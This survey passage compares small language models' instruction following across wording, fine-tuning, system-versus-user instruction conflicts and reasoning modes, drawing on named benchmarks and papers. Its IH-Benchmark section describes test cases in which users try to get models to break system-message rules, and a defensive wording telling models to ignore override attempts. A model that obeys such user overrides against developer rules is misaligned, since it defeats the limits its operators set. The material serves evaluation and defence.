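Ranking models by reliability also changes their order, though less for small ones. Among 26 open models, Gemma 3 27B rose from 17th on IFEval to 7th on reliable@10, while Qwen3 8B fell from joint 7th to 10th and Qwen3 4B from 16th to 19th. The six small models in the first table stayed in the same order relative to one another, but many of the gaps between them were larger on reliable@10 than on IFEval.

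### Whether fine-tuning reduces sensitivity to wording

Fine-tuning can make a small model more consistent if the training examples suit that purpose. Dong and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5 7B on Alpaca's general data slightly lowered its reliable@10, while training it on varied IFEval prompts raised the score by more than 10 points, putting it above Llama 3.1 8B in the table. Sampling several answers and rejecting bad ones helped even more without any training, and lifted Qwen3 4B above Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in the study.

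Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, studied a simpler kind of fine-tuning, with one task and one fixed instruction. The models decided whether a passage answered a search query, and their decisions determined the order of the search results. Choi fine-tuned them on 10,000 query-passage pairs, then tested them with ten other wordings of the instruction.

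The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant passages come first. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of this score across the ten wordings, so 0 would mean that wording made no difference. Choi compared a short training instruction with a longer one that defined relevance in detail:

| Model | Sensitivity before | After training with short instruction | After training with detailed instruction |
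|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 1.7B scored between 0.20 and 0.48 depending on wording alone. Fine-tuning reduced the 1.7B and 4B models' sensitivity to wording by 54 to 71 per cent, whichever instruction Choi used.

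At 8B, neither training instruction produced a statistically reliable change from the starting point, but the difference between their results was statistically reliable. A third instruction, also more detailed than the short one, gave almost the same result as the detailed one. The three instructions differ in several ways at once, so Choi doesn't conclude that short instructions are better. The pattern was weaker in Gemma and absent in Mistral, so one can't predict the effect from size alone.

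The scoring method also affects the measured effect of fine-tuning. In a product-search task, Choi first had Qwen3 8B write "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", and fine-tuning seemed to increase its sensitivity from 0.0121 to 0.0141 or 0.0171, depending on the training instruction. When Choi instead compared the probabilities of the two labels, sensitivity went from 0.0136 to 0.0119 or 0.0138, so the increase largely disappeared. The model had written a valid label more than 99.8 per cent of the time, so formatting errors were not the main cause.

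Choi's results can be reconciled with those of Chatterjee and colleagues, who found that ordinary SFT often made models more sensitive to wording. A model can become steadier on one task while becoming less steady on instructions in general. Chatterjee and colleagues trained base models on general instruction data and measured the probabilities of answers, while Choi trained models already tuned as assistants on a single task and measured how well they did it.

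The improvement could also mean that the model has learned the task and no longer uses the instruction. Such a model would seem perfectly robust because all of Choi's instructions ask for the same judgement. To rule this out, a tester has to change what the instruction asks for and see whether the answer changes with it.

### Instructions that go against habit

SFT examples usually have correct answers, tidy formatting and well-commented code. *Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do the opposite when asked. It has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, covering eight types of request, including writing code without comments, making deliberate mistakes in a text, giving wrong answers on purpose, and offering detailed advice without lists or paragraph breaks. Other language models judge the answers, and the researchers tuned these judges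 until they were 98 per cent accurate on answers whose scores human experts had verified.

Some habits are much harder to break than others. Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, which has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token, scored 76.4 on writing code without comments in English. It scored 14.0 on writing text with deliberate flaws and 14.3 on giving deliberately wrong answers.

Models that did well on IFEval did not always do well on Inverse IFEval. Qwen3-235B-A22B Instruct ranked fifth of 15 models on IFEval, but on Inverse IFEval it ranked 13th in the paper's chart and 15th in its text. Models that reason before answering did better, and Qwen3 8B scored higher with its reasoning mode on than off.

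Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to what they call cognitive inertia, a tendency to keep producing the kind of answer that training rewarded. As evidence, they cite the poor scores of the Qwen3 Instruct models, which have been fine-tuned, but the reasoning versions that scored higher have been fine-tuned too. To show that supervised fine-tuning creates the habit, they would need to test the same model before and after it. Some of the requests may also be difficult for other reasons. For example, it takes some skill to make a deliberate error convincing.

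### Giving a wrong answer on request

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, separated habit from lack of ability. They gave Qwen3.5 models of five sizes the same question under two instructions. One asked for a normal answer. The other asked for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, the opposite sentiment for a review, or twice the answer to a maths problem. Their failure rate counts only questions that the model could answer:

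failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions ÷ questions answered correctly under the normal instruction

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions right. When told to choose a wrong option, it still gives the right answer to 60 of those 80, so its failure rate is 60 ÷ 80, or 75 per cent. The calculation excludes the 20 questions it originally got wrong, so that a weak model's mistakes are not counted as following the instruction.

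Farajidizaji and Raina wrote three versions of each instruction. The table gives the average failure rate for two multiple-choice tests, RACE-Middle (reading comprehension) and ARC-Challenge (school science), and two sentiment tests. The standard deviation across the three wordings is in brackets.

| Model | RACE-Middle | ARC-Challenge | Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | FinancialPhraseBank (news) |
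|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 95.72 (2.15) | 79.75 (13.85) | 93.57 (4.68) | 97.67 (2.63) |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 97.97 (0.57) | 92.06 (4.10) | 84.14 (7.39) | 94.06 (3.38) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 80.74 (12.85) | 36.06 (28.19) | 36.83 (29.76) | 32.54 (27.40) |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 25.09 (6.27) | 20.06 (15.24) | 49.92 (36.89) | 57.29 (47.46) |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.15 (2.00) | 0.53 (0.35) | 8.63 (5.33) | 2.38 (1.28) |

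On RACE-Middle, the instruction told the models not to repeat the right answer. The smallest model repeated it almost every time it knew it, while the 27B model did so only 4.15 per cent of the time. Larger models did not always do better. The 2B model failed more often than the 0.8B model on both multiple-choice tests shown here, and the 9B model failed more often than the 4B model on both sentiment tests.

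The maths results are harder to interpret. On MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems, the failure rate fell to 5.19 per cent at 9B but rose to 17.73 per cent at 27B. The two smallest models solved fewer than 9 per cent of these problems, so their failure rates are based on only a small number of questions. The formula also counts any answer other than the original as a success. If the original answer is 12 and the instruction calls for 24, a reply of 25 still counts as a success, even though it doesn't follow the instruction.

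Multiple-choice scores call for similar caution, because a model choosing at random among four options would pick the right answer a quarter of the time. An average of 25 per cent therefore does not by itself show that the 9B model usually followed the instruction. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made it harder to identify the right option and then avoid it.

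Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that wording matters most between 4 and 9 billion parameters, where models are moving from ignoring such instructions to following them. The multiple-choice and sentiment results mostly fit this, but in maths the spread was widest at 0.8B. The most extreme case is the 9B model on FinancialPhraseBank. Its failure rate averaged 57.29 per cent across three wordings, with a standard deviation of 47.46 percentage points, so the rate must have been about 6 per cent or less with one wording and about 85 per cent or more with another.

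This makes it risky to compare models of 4 to 9 billion parameters using a single wording. Qwen3.5 9B would appear to follow instructions almost perfectly with one phrasing, but to ignore them as often as a much smaller model with another. Farajidizaji and Raina tested only Qwen3.5, so it is unknown whether other families are equally unstable at this size. If they are, rewriting one sentence of the prompt could easily reverse the ranking of two 8B models.

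## Whether models that obey users also obey system instructions

IFEval puts every constraint in the user's message, so a good score shows only that a model follows users' instructions. Developers also need models to follow the instructions in the system message. For example, if a shop's system message requires answers in French and a customer writes "English, please", the assistant should keep answering in French.

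### Why a model has to learn the ranking

Language models have no equivalent of an operating system's privileges, which stop a program from changing a protected file without permission. The chat template labels the system and user messages, but the model receives both as one text, and only its weights determine which instruction it follows when the two conflict.

Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, point out that models learn to prioritize system instructions over user instructions through supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so they can fail to do so even when nobody is trying to make them fail. Ordinary instruction data may teach models to prioritize the latest message instead, because the right answer nearly always does what that message asks.

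In one test, the system message limits the assistant to writing sales emails and tells it not to engage with other topics. The user can't work out how to cancel an Apple TV subscription and asks for an email to Tim Cook. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes the email, while GPT-4o explains what the assistant is for and asks for a product to sell.

Labeling roles more clearly helps only a little. Mu and colleagues added a signal to every token that identifies the role it came from. Across four base models, this raised scores on their handwritten tests by 2 to 5 points, though Qwen2.5 7B gained 14 points on a separate test of rule-following. Even with these labels, a model still has to learn which role's instructions take priority.

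### The system role in chat templates

Chat templates differ in how clearly they separate the developer's text from the user's. Llama 3's template explicitly marks the system message. According to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Gemma 3's template puts the developer's instructions in the first user turn, along with the user's first request. Gemma 4 added a separate system role for these instructions.

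DeepSeek's template for R1, its reasoning model, puts the system message at the start of the conversation without markers of its own. Mu and colleagues cite the copy of this template from an 8B model that DeepSeek built on Llama. Two models from the same family can therefore treat the system role differently if different companies post-trained them.

SmolLM3's template adds a system turn even when the developer doesn't supply one. It contains the model's knowledge cutoff, today's date and the reasoning mode, followed by the developer's custom instructions. If there are none, the template inserts a sentence introducing the model as a helpful assistant named SmolLM.

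### A fault that the benchmarks missed

This default sentence contributed to a serious mistake during SmolLM3's development. An early SFT mixture had 96,555 examples, 64 per cent of them from two versions of SystemChats, a dataset whose system messages give the assistant a character to play. The benchmark scores looked fine, but the model ignored the system message when the team asked it to act like a pirate.

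A bug in the data-processing code emptied the custom-instructions field in every example, so the template inserted its default system message. In one example, a vampire helps someone set up an iPhone, but the system message describes a helpful assistant named SmolLM. Such examples trained the model to adopt a character regardless of the system message, and it tended to switch character in the middle of a conversation.

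Benchmark scores, including IFEval, did not change after Hugging Face fixed the bug. The faulty and corrected models had the same size, pretraining and example answers. The evidence that they behaved differently is informal, because Hugging Face reports no score for obeying system messages.

### Training on real system messages

Mu and colleagues built training data from 1,850 system messages that people wrote for assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store and Hugging Face's HuggingChat. The messages contained an average of 5.1 guardrails, rules that an assistant clearly either follows or breaks, whereas IFEval prompts have at most three constraints.

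One system message describes Carlos, a duck in Baltimore's harbour who may reply only with quacks and descriptions of his actions. For each system message, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that fit its rules, such as asking the duck's name, and five that conflict with them, such as ordering him to speak English. GPT-4o then wrote the answers, producing 18,497 SFT examples.

For DPO, the researchers paired about 10,000 of these answers with worse ones from Mistral 7B. They added 20,000 pairs from existing datasets. In these pairs, the rejected answer followed a different system message or a looser version of the constraints.

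They then trained four base models in three ways. Generic SFT used examples with bland system messages, such as "You are an AI assistant". Targeted SFT used the same number of examples, about 151,000, from a mixture that included the new data. The third method added DPO to targeted SFT.

The table shows results on two tests. The first has 239 handwritten cases based on 14 system messages that the researchers kept out of training. In some cases the user's request conflicts with the system message's rules, and about half the cases add a list of banned words. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched the researchers' own on 94 per cent of a sample. The second test, System-IFEval, moves IFEval's constraints into the system message and leaves the task in the user's message, so the two messages don't conflict.

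| Base model | Handwritten: generic SFT | Targeted SFT | With DPO | System-IFEval: generic SFT | Targeted SFT | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.9 | 46.0 | 64.9 | 52.1 | 59.4 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.4 | 37.7 | 56.9 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 68.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.1 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 35.1 | 44.5 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.2 | 35.6 | 56.5 | 39.1 | 39.8 | 69.1 |

On the handwritten cases, targeted SFT added 6 to 13 points and DPO added another 15 to 21. DPO's effect here was much larger than its effect on constraint following in Olmo 3. The choice of preference pairs probably explains much of the difference, because Mu and colleagues built theirs so that the rejected answer would tend to break a rule that the chosen answer kept. The training method mattered too. SimPO was unstable at DPO's learning rate, and at a lower rate it added less than 3 points on these cases.

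The choice of base model also made a large difference. After targeted SFT and DPO, Llama 3 8B scored 19 points higher than OLMo 2 7B on the handwritten cases. Llama 3.2 3B beat OLMo 2 by 11 points with less than half as many parameters. Better general knowledge can't explain these gaps, because OLMo 2 scored higher than both Llama models on MMLU. The result supports the view that pretraining limits what later training can achieve, although the fine-tuning recipe may have suited Llama better.

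Mu and colleagues also applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. DPO alone raised the model's score on the handwritten cases from 47.3 to 72.0. Targeted SFT followed by DPO raised it to 66.9, but scored higher on System-IFEval than DPO alone (83.8 against 77.0). The model trained with both steps outscored GPT-4o mini on all five of the paper's benchmarks, though its 2.5-point lead on the handwritten cases is within the margin of error.

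GPT-4o wrote the preferred answers and judged the handwritten cases, so it may have favoured models trained to answer as it does. Such a bias can't explain the gains on System-IFEval, because a program scores that benchmark.

### Amplifying the system message

Developers can also strengthen a system message without any training. In classifier-free guidance, software computes each token's probability twice, with and without the system message, and exaggerates the difference:

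score = log *p*(without) + γ × (log *p*(with) − log *p*(without))

When γ is 1, this is ordinary generation. Suppose the system message asks for French, and the first word will be either "Bonjour" or "Hello". With the system message, "Bonjour" has a log-probability of −1.5 and "Hello" has −1.0, so "Hello" is more likely. Without it, the log-probabilities are −4.0 and −0.5. If γ is 1.5, "Bonjour" scores −4.0 + 1.5 × 2.5 = −0.25 and "Hello" scores −0.5 + 1.5 × (−0.5) = −1.25, so the model answers in French.

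On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, guidance raised the System-IFEval score from 66.6 to 77.2. The system message was therefore already influencing the model's output, but too weakly. After targeted SFT and DPO, guidance added only about one point, which suggests that training had already corrected most of this weakness. Mu and colleagues chose the guidance strength γ for each benchmark by its score on that same benchmark, so these gains are somewhat overstated.

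### Many rules at once

Even the best of these small models broke a rule in more than a quarter of the handwritten cases, and lists of banned words made the cases considerably harder. Mu and colleagues also tested how well models follow rules as the number of rules grows. They added between 1 and 20 rules to the system message of a text adventure game. Each rule required certain text under a certain condition, and none conflicted with anything the user asked.

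In a test by Mu and colleagues, a model passed only if it followed every rule in the conversation. The pass rates of five large models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, fell towards zero as the number of rules increased. Part of this decline follows from the pass criterion, because a model that follows each rule 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would follow all of 20 rules only 36 per cent of the time. Still, a developer who writes 20 rules needs the model to follow all of them. The researchers did not run this test on small models.

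### When the user contradicts the rule

*Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on everyday conflicts, using tasks from an existing benchmark, IHEval. Its authors are not the team that developed CPO. In the rule-following tasks, a higher-priority message sets a requirement, such as answering in exactly one word, while in others it gives the model a job, such as identifying the language of a text.

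Each task has three versions. The first gives only the main instruction, the second adds compatible instructions, and the third adds conflicting ones.

| Task and model | Main instruction only | Compatible | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, one turn: Qwen3 4B | 88.4 | 84.3 | 33.5 |
| Rules, one turn: Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6 | 71.0 | 13.8 |
| Language detection: Qwen3 4B | 95.8 | 79.8 | 4.5 |
| Language detection: Llama 3.1 8B | 100.0 | 95.4 | 0.6 |

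Extra text lowers scores even when it is compatible with the rule, but text that conflicts with the rule lowers them far more. Qwen3 4B follows the rule more than twice as often as Llama 3.1 8B, with half as many parameters. Scores fall further when the conflict is repeated. In two-turn conversations where the user contradicted the rule both times, most untrained versions scored below 15 per cent unless the system message emphasized that the rule must be followed.

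Yang and colleagues first tried to resolve conflicts outside the model. Their software splits the messages into single instructions, uses another model to find pairs that conflict, and keeps the combination with the greatest total weight that contains no conflicting pair. The weights are

weight = *B*^(*K* − *A*)

where *A* is 0 for system messages, 1 for user messages and 2 for everything else, *K* is the depth of the hierarchy, and *B* is a large number.

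Suppose *B* is 10 and *K* is 2. The system message requires JSON, a structured data format, and the user asks for an advertisement in plain text. The JSON rule weighs 100, and the user's two instructions, to write an advertisement and to use plain text, weigh 10 each. Keeping JSON and the advertisement gives a total of 110, while keeping the advertisement and plain text gives 20. The software therefore drops only the request for plain text. *B* has to be large enough that all the user instructions combined can never outweigh one system instruction.

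The software then gives the model the remaining instructions, with a note about any it has rejected. This raised Qwen3 4B's score on conflicting single-turn rules only from 33.5 to 33.8. If the software had caught every conflict and the model had followed the notes, the score should have come close to the 88.4 for the main instruction alone. Either the software missed most of the conflicts or the model followed the rejected instructions anyway.

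Training worked better. Yang and colleagues made 43,380 examples, about 70 per cent of which contained conflicts, and paired an answer that respects the ranking with one that does not. DPO on these pairs raised the single-turn conflict score from 33.5 to 47.6 for Qwen3 and from 13.8 to 41.9 for Llama. The team's own loss function raised the scores only to 35.5 and 14.7.

The same training data had very different side effects on the two models. SFT raised Qwen3's conflict score to 61.6 but cut Llama's score on rules without conflict from 79.6 to 27.0. DPO was safer, but on language detection with compatible instructions it still lowered Llama's score from 95.4 to 47.9, while raising Qwen3's from 79.8 to 89.8. Data that teaches one small model to follow system messages may therefore not do the same for another.

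### Gemma and Qwen on IH-Benchmark

A broader comparison of model families exists only at larger sizes. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, and all the open models of known size had at least 10 billion parameters. In each of its 499 cases, a user's request conflicts with the system message. The conflicts cover language, format, permitted topics, accuracy, disclosure and the use of software tools.

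The conflicts are deliberately simple. If the system message forbids the word "example", the user may ask the model to say it, or may ask indirectly what "e.g." means and for a couple of examples. A program checks the answers where possible, and a language model grades the rest. Separate cases keep the rule but remove the conflict, to check that a model can do the task at all.

Gemma 4 26B-A4B is the closest to a small model, because it uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. The table compares Gemma 4 with reasoning off and Qwen3:

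| Model | All conflicts | Format and language conflicts | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.3 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 84.4 | 87.3 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 71.6 | 62.3 | 93.1 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 60.4 | 62.0 | 94.8 |

The Qwen models rarely fail when system and user instructions don't conflict, so most of the gap comes from how they handle conflicts. Qwen3 235B-A22B has nine times as many parameters as the smaller Gemma model but scores 24 points lower. Gemma's advantage may not hold for its smallest models or against newer versions of Qwen, since McCauley and colleagues tested neither.

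Much of the gap also depends on how firmly the developer words the rule. In 99 cases where the user directly asked the model to break a rule, Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 72.9 and Qwen3 Next scored 44.0 when the system message simply stated the rule. When the system message also told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule, the scores rose to 95.1 and 87.9, and the gap shrank from 29 points to 7.

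The average over all 32 configurations rose from 78.3 to 93.2 with the firmer wording, then fell to 85.0 with the strictest version, which also prescribed the exact refusal. Models now also had to give that refusal to pass, so the drop doesn't mean that they broke the original rule more often.

### Whether user scores predict system scores

The data are too thin to say how well a model's score on user constraints predicts its score on system messages, even among models of one size. Mu and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing the same constraints once at the start of the user's message and once in the system message. They included only three small models, all from the Llama 3 series:

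| Model | Constraints in user message | Constraints in system message |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.9 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, targeted SFT | 56.0 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, generic SFT | 53.4 | 50.9 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Meta's model leads the one with targeted SFT by 22 points when the constraints come from the user and by only 7 when they come from the system message. The two versions of Llama 3 8B are too close to separate on user constraints but differ by almost 9 points on system constraints. Two models with equal IFEval scores could therefore perform noticeably differently when the developer moves the same constraints into the system message.

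These constraints don't conflict with anything, so the comparison leaves out the harder part of obeying a system message. Yang and colleagues tested the only two small models whose scores under conflict can be compared. Qwen3 4B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B both with and without conflict, but two models of different sizes can't establish a pattern.

Training experiments show that the two abilities can change separately. DPO raised Qwen3 4B's conflict score by 14 points while its score on the same kind of rules without conflict stayed at 88. Llama's conflict score tripled while its score without conflict fell by 3 points. On a test like IFEval, Qwen's improvement would not have shown up, and Llama might have looked slightly worse.

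Results from larger models also give reason to doubt that models that obey users obey system instructions. Qwen3 235B-A22B did well on ordinary IFEval in the *Inverse IFEval* study, but it had the second-lowest score of the 32 configurations McCauley and colleagues tested when users contradicted the system message. The two teams may have used different releases of the model.

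## Whether training a model to reason helps or harms instruction following

Many small models of the same size now differ mainly in whether their developers trained them to write out reasoning before answering, as with the 7B Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3.

Training on reasoning changes a model's weights, whereas writing out reasoning changes only how the model handles a given prompt, so the two can have different effects. Qwen3 models use the same weights whether reasoning is turned on or off. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when it is off, the chat template inserts an empty reasoning block and the model goes straight to its answer.

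### How reasoning could help or hurt

If a prompt asks for four paragraphs, the second starting with "However", and at least six uses of the letter q, a model that reasons first can pick words containing a q, plan the paragraphs and count before it begins the answer. Without reasoning, it has to meet these requirements as it writes. *LogicIF* (2025) examined cases in which Claude Sonnet 4, a large model, succeeded only with reasoning on. In these cases, the model had either found the answer while reasoning or written a detailed plan first.

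*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes how reasoning can harm instruction following. The researchers asked models to think step by step, then read the answers. Some models planned the content carefully but forgot a simple rule, such as a word limit. Others added something helpful that broke a rule, such as an English translation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

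They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. After reasoning, models gave less weight to the words that stated the constraints. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that models gave more weight to the constraints in failed answers. The two results are compatible because Qi, Peng and colleagues judged failure by whether the solution to a maths problem was wrong, not whether the answer broke a constraint.

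The rewards used in training can add to the harm. If a program rewards only the correct final number, a correct answer that ignores a word limit gets the same reward as one that follows it.

### MathIF

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a benchmark that tests whether reasoning models still follow constraints while solving mathematics problems. Its 420 problems range from school exercises to competition questions, and each comes with one to three constraints that code can check. The main score is the share of answers that meet every constraint, whether or not the solution is correct.

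All 23 models ran at a temperature of 1.0 with a limit of 16,384 tokens. Qwen3 14B scored highest, at 50.71. The smaller models below include two "R1-Distill" models, which DeepSeek trained on reasoning generated by R1.

| Model | All constraints met | Problems solved without constraints | Problems solved with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 44.05 | 68.10 | 58.57 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.86 | 69.52 | 66.43 |
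| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.43 | 65.24 | 48.57 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.14 | 59.76 | 36.43 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | 13.57 | 52.86 | 51.90 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct | 9.05 | 46.90 | 37.14 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and obedience trade off against each other. The comparison between models doesn't support this, because the models that solved more problems generally followed more constraints too. Their training experiments are better evidence. They trained Qwen2.5 base models on about 18,000 reasoning examples written by QwQ-32B, on reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions, or on both:

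| Training | 1.5B: all constraints met | 7B: all constraints met | 7B: average on maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| SFT on reasoning | 7.86 | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 7.86 | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 9.52 | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| The same, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 10.95 | 14.52 | 24.80 |

The 7B model's score was already low and fell by about half, which is more than chance would explain. The changes at 1.5B were all within the margin of error. These were base models that could barely follow constraints, so the experiment can't show how much a finished assistant would lose.

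The small reward for marking off the reasoning removed most of the 7B model's loss in instruction following, possibly because the marks let the scoring program separate the answer from the reasoning. Fu and colleagues do not say whether they removed the reasoning before checking constraints, but they note that models without such marks generally did worse than others of their size.

Longer reasoning was associated with lower compliance, but harder problems could cause both. Qwen3 8B met every constraint on 56.67 per cent of the GSM8K problems and 20.00 per cent of the competition problems. To test the effect of length directly, Fu and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to stop reasoning. The model met fewer constraints the more often they added it.

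Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, raised the 1.5B model's score from 17.14 to 21.66 and that of Qwen3 32B from 43.81 to 59.29. The models could therefore meet some of the constraints they had been breaking, which supports the idea that long reasoning draws a model's focus away from its instructions. However, the reminder also lowered the share of problems solved, by 9 points for the small model and 6 for the large one.

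### Reasoning and ordinary variants of one base

Qi and colleagues compared released models from the same family that had gone through different post-training. Their scores are instruction-level accuracy on IFEval, at a temperature of 0 and with a limit of 8,192 tokens:

| Post-training | Qwen2.5 1.5B family | Llama 3.1 8B family |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 53.8 | 83.5 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 49.9 | 69.9 |
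| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 29.0 | 82.6 |

Different starting points probably explain why reinforcement learning on mathematics appears to severely harm instruction following in one family but not the other. The 1.5B model is Open-Reasoner-Zero, whose developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, so it had no assistant training to lose. Djuhera and colleagues found that base models often score this low on IFEval. The Llama variant almost certainly started from an assistant, because it scored almost as high as Meta's assistant, and maths rewards alone could hardly have raised a base model to that level.

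The long-reasoning models also differ from the ordinary assistants in more than reasoning training. DeepSeek built its 1.5B model on Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, while the ordinary assistant comes from the general base model. The ordinary assistants also went through preference tuning. The 3.9-point gap at 1.5B could be due to chance, but the 13.6-point gap for Llama is too large to be.

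The size of the harm also depends on who measures it. Three teams tested both Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on IFEval:

| Tester | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 63.6 | 30.9 | 32.7 |
| Ettinger and colleagues | 73.4 | 59.6 | 13.8 |
| Qi and colleagues | 80.6 | 71.6 | 9.0 |

The teams did not all use the same IFEval score, but Li and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both used instruction-level scores and a temperature of 0, so the choice of score can't explain why Li and colleagues found a gap more than three times as large. Token limits and leftover reasoning text can also distort reasoning models' scores. Ettinger and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens and report removing the reasoning before scoring, so their gap of 13.8 points is probably the best estimate. Qi and colleagues do not describe how they handled the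 reasoning text.

### The Olmo 3 warm start

Training on reasoning might help a model that never reasons aloud. To test this, Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate version of Olmo 3 7B Instruct in two ways. One run went straight to ordinary SFT. The other, which they call a warm start, began from the checkpoint already trained with SFT on the Think model's reasoning examples.

The warm start raised IFEval from 81.0 to 84.7 and the average score on ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8. The model's answers stayed about as short as before and contained no reasoning traces, so the benefit came from the earlier training rather than from planning each answer.

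However, reasoning may not have caused the 3.7-point gain. The Think examples also included many constraint prompts, so the warm-started model had far more training on the tested skill, and it had trained for longer overall. A fairer test would remove the constraint prompts from the reasoning data, or keep them and remove the reasoning. The gain is also small enough that it could be due to chance if the two runs are treated as independent samples.

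Ettinger and colleagues got the opposite result in another experiment. They continued SFT on a 7B Think checkpoint using reasoning and answers from Qwen3 32B, and its IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 76.0. Its scores on knowledge, mathematics and code also fell. The team suspects that these answers were weaker than the ones the model had already learned from. The team had filtered the new answers by topic but had not used a program to check that they met the constraints.

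### Reasoning switched on and off

A model with a reasoning switch allows a cleaner comparison because nothing about its training changes. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested Qwen3 and Hunyuan, a model family from the Chinese company Tencent, on IFEval in both modes. The models always picked the most likely token, and the scoring program saw only the final answer, after the reasoning block had been removed. The description of the setup gives no token limit. These are the strict prompt-level scores of the small models:

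| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | −3.52 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | −2.40 |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | −1.30 |
| Hunyuan 1.8B | 48.06 | 49.72 | +1.66 |
| Hunyuan 4B | 61.37 | 64.70 | +3.33 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 63.40 | 63.40 | 0.00 |

A paired test can't rule out chance for any single change in the table. Other details of the setup seem to matter more than whether reasoning is on or off, since ZTE's score of the same type for Qwen3 8B with reasoning off was more than 7 points higher.

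Although the average changes are small, switching modes changed the pass or fail result on 11.6 per cent of prompts for Qwen3 8B and on 20 to 24 per cent for the smallest models in each family. Senthil Kumar grouped the constraints by how reasoning affected scores on them. Reasoning raised Qwen3's scores by an average of 5.3 points on constraints that need planning across the whole answer, such as word counts and letter frequencies. It lowered them by 8.5 points on constraints that a single slip can break, such as avoiding commas or ending on an exact phrase.

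The division into planning and exact-form constraints is partly circular for Qwen3, because Senthil Kumar formed the groups after seeing Qwen3's results. Hunyuan, the independent check, showed the same pattern. In the three small models, scores on planning constraints rose by 10.6 to 20.1 points, while scores on exact-form constraints fell by 5.3 to 9.6 points.

Longer answers explain much of the loss, because they have more places for an error such as a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of Qwen3 answers with similar lengths, the loss on exact-form constraints shrank from 8.5 points to around 2.

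For planning constraints, how closely a model's reasoning addressed the rule had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with whether the model obeyed it. Li and colleagues found that checking a draft can help at least some models more than reasoning beforehand. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 63.6 when it answered directly, 57.7 when told to think step by step, and 74.3 when it also reviewed and revised its answer. Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 75.2 when it answered directly but 65.1 with the same review.

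Ettinger and colleagues also tested Qwen3 8B in both modes, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of always picking the most likely token. Qwen3 VL 8B has no switch, but Qwen released separate reasoning and ordinary versions, which make a looser comparison:

| Model | IFEval: direct | IFEval: reasoning | IFBench: direct | IFBench: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 86.3 | 87.4 | 29.3 | 37.1 |
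| Qwen3 VL 8B | 87.8 | 85.5 | 34.0 | 40.4 |

Reasoning made little difference on IFEval but added 6 to 8 points on IFBench. This may be because many IFBench constraints involve counting and ratios, where planning should help. Unfamiliar constraints may also need more reasoning than ones that appeared thousands of times in training.

The effect of reasoning also varies with language. *IndicIFEval* (2026) tests models in 14 Indian languages on constraints that code can check. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3 models' scores by about 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap with English, though the 0.6B model barely benefited. Reasoning slightly lowered scores in the same model family on Senthil Kumar's English prompts. It seems to help most where models are least reliable when answering directly.

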